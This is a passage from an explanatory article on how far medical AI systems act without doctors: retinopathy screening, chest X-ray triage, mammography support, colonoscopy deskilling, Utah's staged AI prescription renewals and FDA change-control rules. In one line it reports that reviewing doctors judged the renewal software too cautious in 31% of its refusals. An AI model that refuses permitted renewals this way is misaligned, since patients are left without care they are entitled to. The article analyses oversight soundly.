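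Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) described the trial in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*. They enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care sites. The camera operators had no experience of eye imaging and received four hours of training. The developers locked the software before the trial. For the reference standard, professional photographers took more extensive images, and an independent reading centre graded them.

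Among the 819 participants with complete results, the system detected 87.2% of those with the disease (its sensitivity) and cleared 90.7% of those without it (its specificity). The targets were 85% and 82.5%. Only 198 participants had the disease, so the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity was wide, from about 82% to 91%, and the true figure could be below the target. The system gave a result for 96% of patients.

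At those rates, if 100 of 1,000 patients had the disease, IDx-DR would refer 87 of them and miss 13. It would also refer about 84 healthy patients.

The FDA authorised IDx-DR for adults aged 22 or over with no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. The agency advised against using it on pregnant women, whose retinopathy can progress quickly, and on people with symptoms such as persistent vision loss or floaters, or with a history of eye surgery, injections or laser treatment. The system doesn't detect other eye diseases, so it can't replace a full examination.

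Several features of the task allowed the developer to skip a period as a specialist's adviser:

- The disease was common enough for a trial of ordinary size to measure the error rate. The traffic detector, by contrast, needed 30,000 encounters on a collision course.
- Errors usually leave time for correction. A healthy patient who gets a referral has an unnecessary examination, and a patient whose disease the system misses should be screened again in a year, although some will lose sight in the meantime.
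- The answers don't change the next input. The detector's own turn could blind it, but a diagnosis has no effect on the next patient's photographs.
- The clinic had no eye specialist to advise. The FDA said that about half of patients with diabetes don't see an eye doctor every year, so a system that needed a specialist's consent would have missed many of the people it was meant to reach.

### X-rays that no radiologist reads

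In 2022, the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification for ChestLink, which reports chest X-rays by itself only when it is highly confident that they show nothing abnormal. Radiologists report the rest.

Plesner and colleagues (2023) tested the software retrospectively on X-rays from 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals, using the readings of three chest radiologists as the reference. The software flagged 1,090 of 1,100 abnormal X-rays and all but one of the 617 with critical findings. The hospitals' original reports identified only 72% of the abnormal X-rays, although radiologists may leave out minor findings they consider irrelevant.

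ChestLink achieved this by clearing only 120 of the 429 normal X-rays, or about 8% of all the X-rays in the study. A developer can make an autonomous system safer by letting it decline difficult cases if someone else is available to take them, but an autonomous aeroplane has no such backup when it encounters another aircraft in haze.

Oxipit introduces the product in stages at each hospital. It first runs the software on past X-rays to see how many it could report, then has radiologists check its reports, and finally lets it report alone. These stages come after regulatory approval and test whether the product works with the hospital's equipment and patients.

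### What the doctor adds

The MASAI trial in Sweden tested AI support in breast screening, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard reading or AI-supported reading. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 9 or lower, and two read the rest. The radiologists could see the score and any areas the software marked as suspicious.

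| Result | AI-supported | Standard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

In a cancer screening trial in one region of Sweden, radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings than those in the control group. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. They had planned to test whether cancers between screenings would be no more than 20% more frequent with AI, and the trial met that standard. These cancers were less frequent with AI, but the difference could be due to chance. Sensitivity was higher with AI, which calls for some caution because finding extra cancers that would never have harmed anyone also raises sensitivity. The trial tested only one AI product.

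A radiologist still read every mammogram, so the AI never made a diagnosis alone. But the AI's score determined, without anyone's consent, whether a second radiologist read the mammogram too. Software that is only advisory in diagnosis can therefore still be authoritative over how much human attention a patient gets.

MASAI had no AI-only group. In an earlier Swedish study by Dembrower and colleagues (2023), two radiologists and an AI system independently read mammograms from the same 55,581 women. Two radiologists found 250 cancers, one radiologist with AI found 261, and AI alone found 246. But radiologists discussed every flagged case before recalling a woman, so "AI alone" still relied on people to reject false alarms. The results favour using a radiologist and an AI as separate readers.

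When a doctor sees the AI's answer and then decides, some of the AI's accuracy is often lost, as the pooled experiments on people working with AI also found. Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors difficult diagnostic cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, doctors with ordinary references scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. In a later experiment on choosing treatment, access to GPT-4 raised doctors' scores to about the level of GPT-4 alone. Both experiments used written cases and a model that is now old.

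Agarwal and colleagues (2023) found that radiologists reading chest X-rays gave too little weight to the AI's predictions and treated them as if they were independent of what the radiologists saw themselves. They concluded that hospitals would often do better to give each case to either the radiologist or the AI than to have the radiologist decide with the AI's help. ChestLink divides the work this way.

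### Colonoscopy after AI

An advisory period may also weaken the skills of the people who are supposed to check the system. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible polyps during colonoscopy. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

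The study was observational, so something else may have changed at the same time. Critics pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The two groups of patients may also have differed in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for. Three months seems a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill, though they could easily get used to waiting for the software to highlight a polyp.

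Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations with AI, a lower rate than they had achieved without AI before it was introduced. In a 2023 meta-analysis of randomised trials, Hassan and colleagues found that AI raised detection from about 36% to 44%. Unless the software performed unusually poorly in Poland, some of the decline in detection there probably came from a change in patients or working conditions. The Polish study is a good reason to run a randomised trial of deskilling, but it doesn't establish that AI caused the decline.

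### Utah's prescription renewals

In January 2026, Utah announced that software from the company Doctronic would renew prescriptions, with doctors' supervision decreasing in stages. The parties had signed the terms in October 2025, despite the title of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). A renewal works like this:

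1. The patient proves her identity and photographs her medicine's label.
2. The software checks the prescription against a national database and asks about side effects, other medicines and changes in her health.
3. If renewal seems appropriate, it sends the pharmacy a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it refers her to a doctor.

The software may not start a treatment, change a dose or renew controlled drugs. The agreement has three stages:

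| Stage | Patients | Doctors' review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Press accounts differ on these numbers. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) put the first stage at 250 prescriptions per drug class, which would be much stricter. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* described the second stage as a review of only 10% of cases. The state can amend the plan in writing, so the terms may have changed.

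The software has gained authority slowly. Origo's Hungarian article *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reported in October that doctors still had to approve every prescription renewal.

In *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, Mello (2026) counted 192 eligible drugs, so the first 250 patients average little more than one per drug. Even if none of them came to harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about one in 83, at 95% confidence. The original list included the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, for which a wrong decision can lead to a stroke or serious bleeding.

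The agreement requires Doctronic to report how often doctors agree with the software, but sets no minimum. The state can end the programme at any time, and Origo reports that officials may allow more independence only if earlier results justify it. Without a minimum, they will have to decide which results are good enough after seeing them.

Fierce Healthcare reported the first five months' results. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. A second doctor then reviewed the cases where the first wanted more information. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two considered renewal appropriate. This procedure could only raise the agreement rate, because no second doctor checked the renewals that the first had approved. Doctronic's own doctors did the reviewing, although the state has since begun an independent review.

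When the software declined to renew, doctors considered it too cautious 31% of the time. Doctronic said it could adjust the system to approve more renewals, but the adjusted system would need its own evidence.

The doctors also judged each case from information the software had collected. If a patient doesn't mention a new kidney problem, both the software and the reviewer may miss it. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether to require access to patients' existing health records.

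In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the programme's immediate suspension, partly because the state hadn't consulted it. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) declined, pointing out that a doctor reviewed every renewal. That was a good answer for the first stage, but the objections mainly concern the later stages. The American College of Physicians argued that a renewal can be an important chance to notice a worsening condition, and Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, objected that review would become episodic.

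After about three months, the state's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefit yet. Outside testers had found weaknesses that a malicious user might exploit. According to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene.

On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health also began offering AI prescriptions in Utah for eight acne creams and gels, including to patients who have never used them. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that doctors review prescriptions for the first 100 patients in advance, those for the next 400 patients weekly after the fact, and then at least 10% of prescriptions each month. A doctor chosen by the licensing board oversees the reviews. The stages are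 shorter than Doctronic's, which is reasonable for drugs whose most likely side effects are redness and dry skin. HealthDay adds that two other companies in Utah need written approval before they reduce human oversight, and that the state has removed two drugs from Doctronic's list.

### Changes approved in advance

The FDA has its own way of approving later versions of a product. In 2022, Congress allowed it to authorise a predetermined change control plan, under which a developer can make specified changes to a device without a new application. In final guidance issued in December 2024, the FDA asked for three parts:

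- a description of each planned change;
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, testing it against set criteria and releasing the update;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, including how they affect one another.

A developer could use such a plan to retrain a retinopathy system on more photographs or make it work with another camera. If the new version failed the agreed tests, the developer couldn't release it under the plan.

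A developer generally can't use a predetermined change control plan to turn an advisory system into an autonomous one, because the FDA expects changes under such a plan to stay within the device's intended use. In a 2019 discussion paper, the agency gave the move from aiding diagnosis to providing a definitive diagnosis as an example of a change to intended use. The developer would normally need to submit a new application with evidence of how the software performs on its own.

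A plan might still allow a limited increase in autonomy. If the FDA had authorised a system like ChestLink to report normal X-rays by itself, the plan might let the developer raise the share that the system reports from 8% to 15%, provided that it still missed no more than an agreed number of abnormal ones. The system's role would stay the same, but it would report more patients' X-rays without a radiologist, so the developer would have to test it on the harder X-rays that it had previously left to radiologists.
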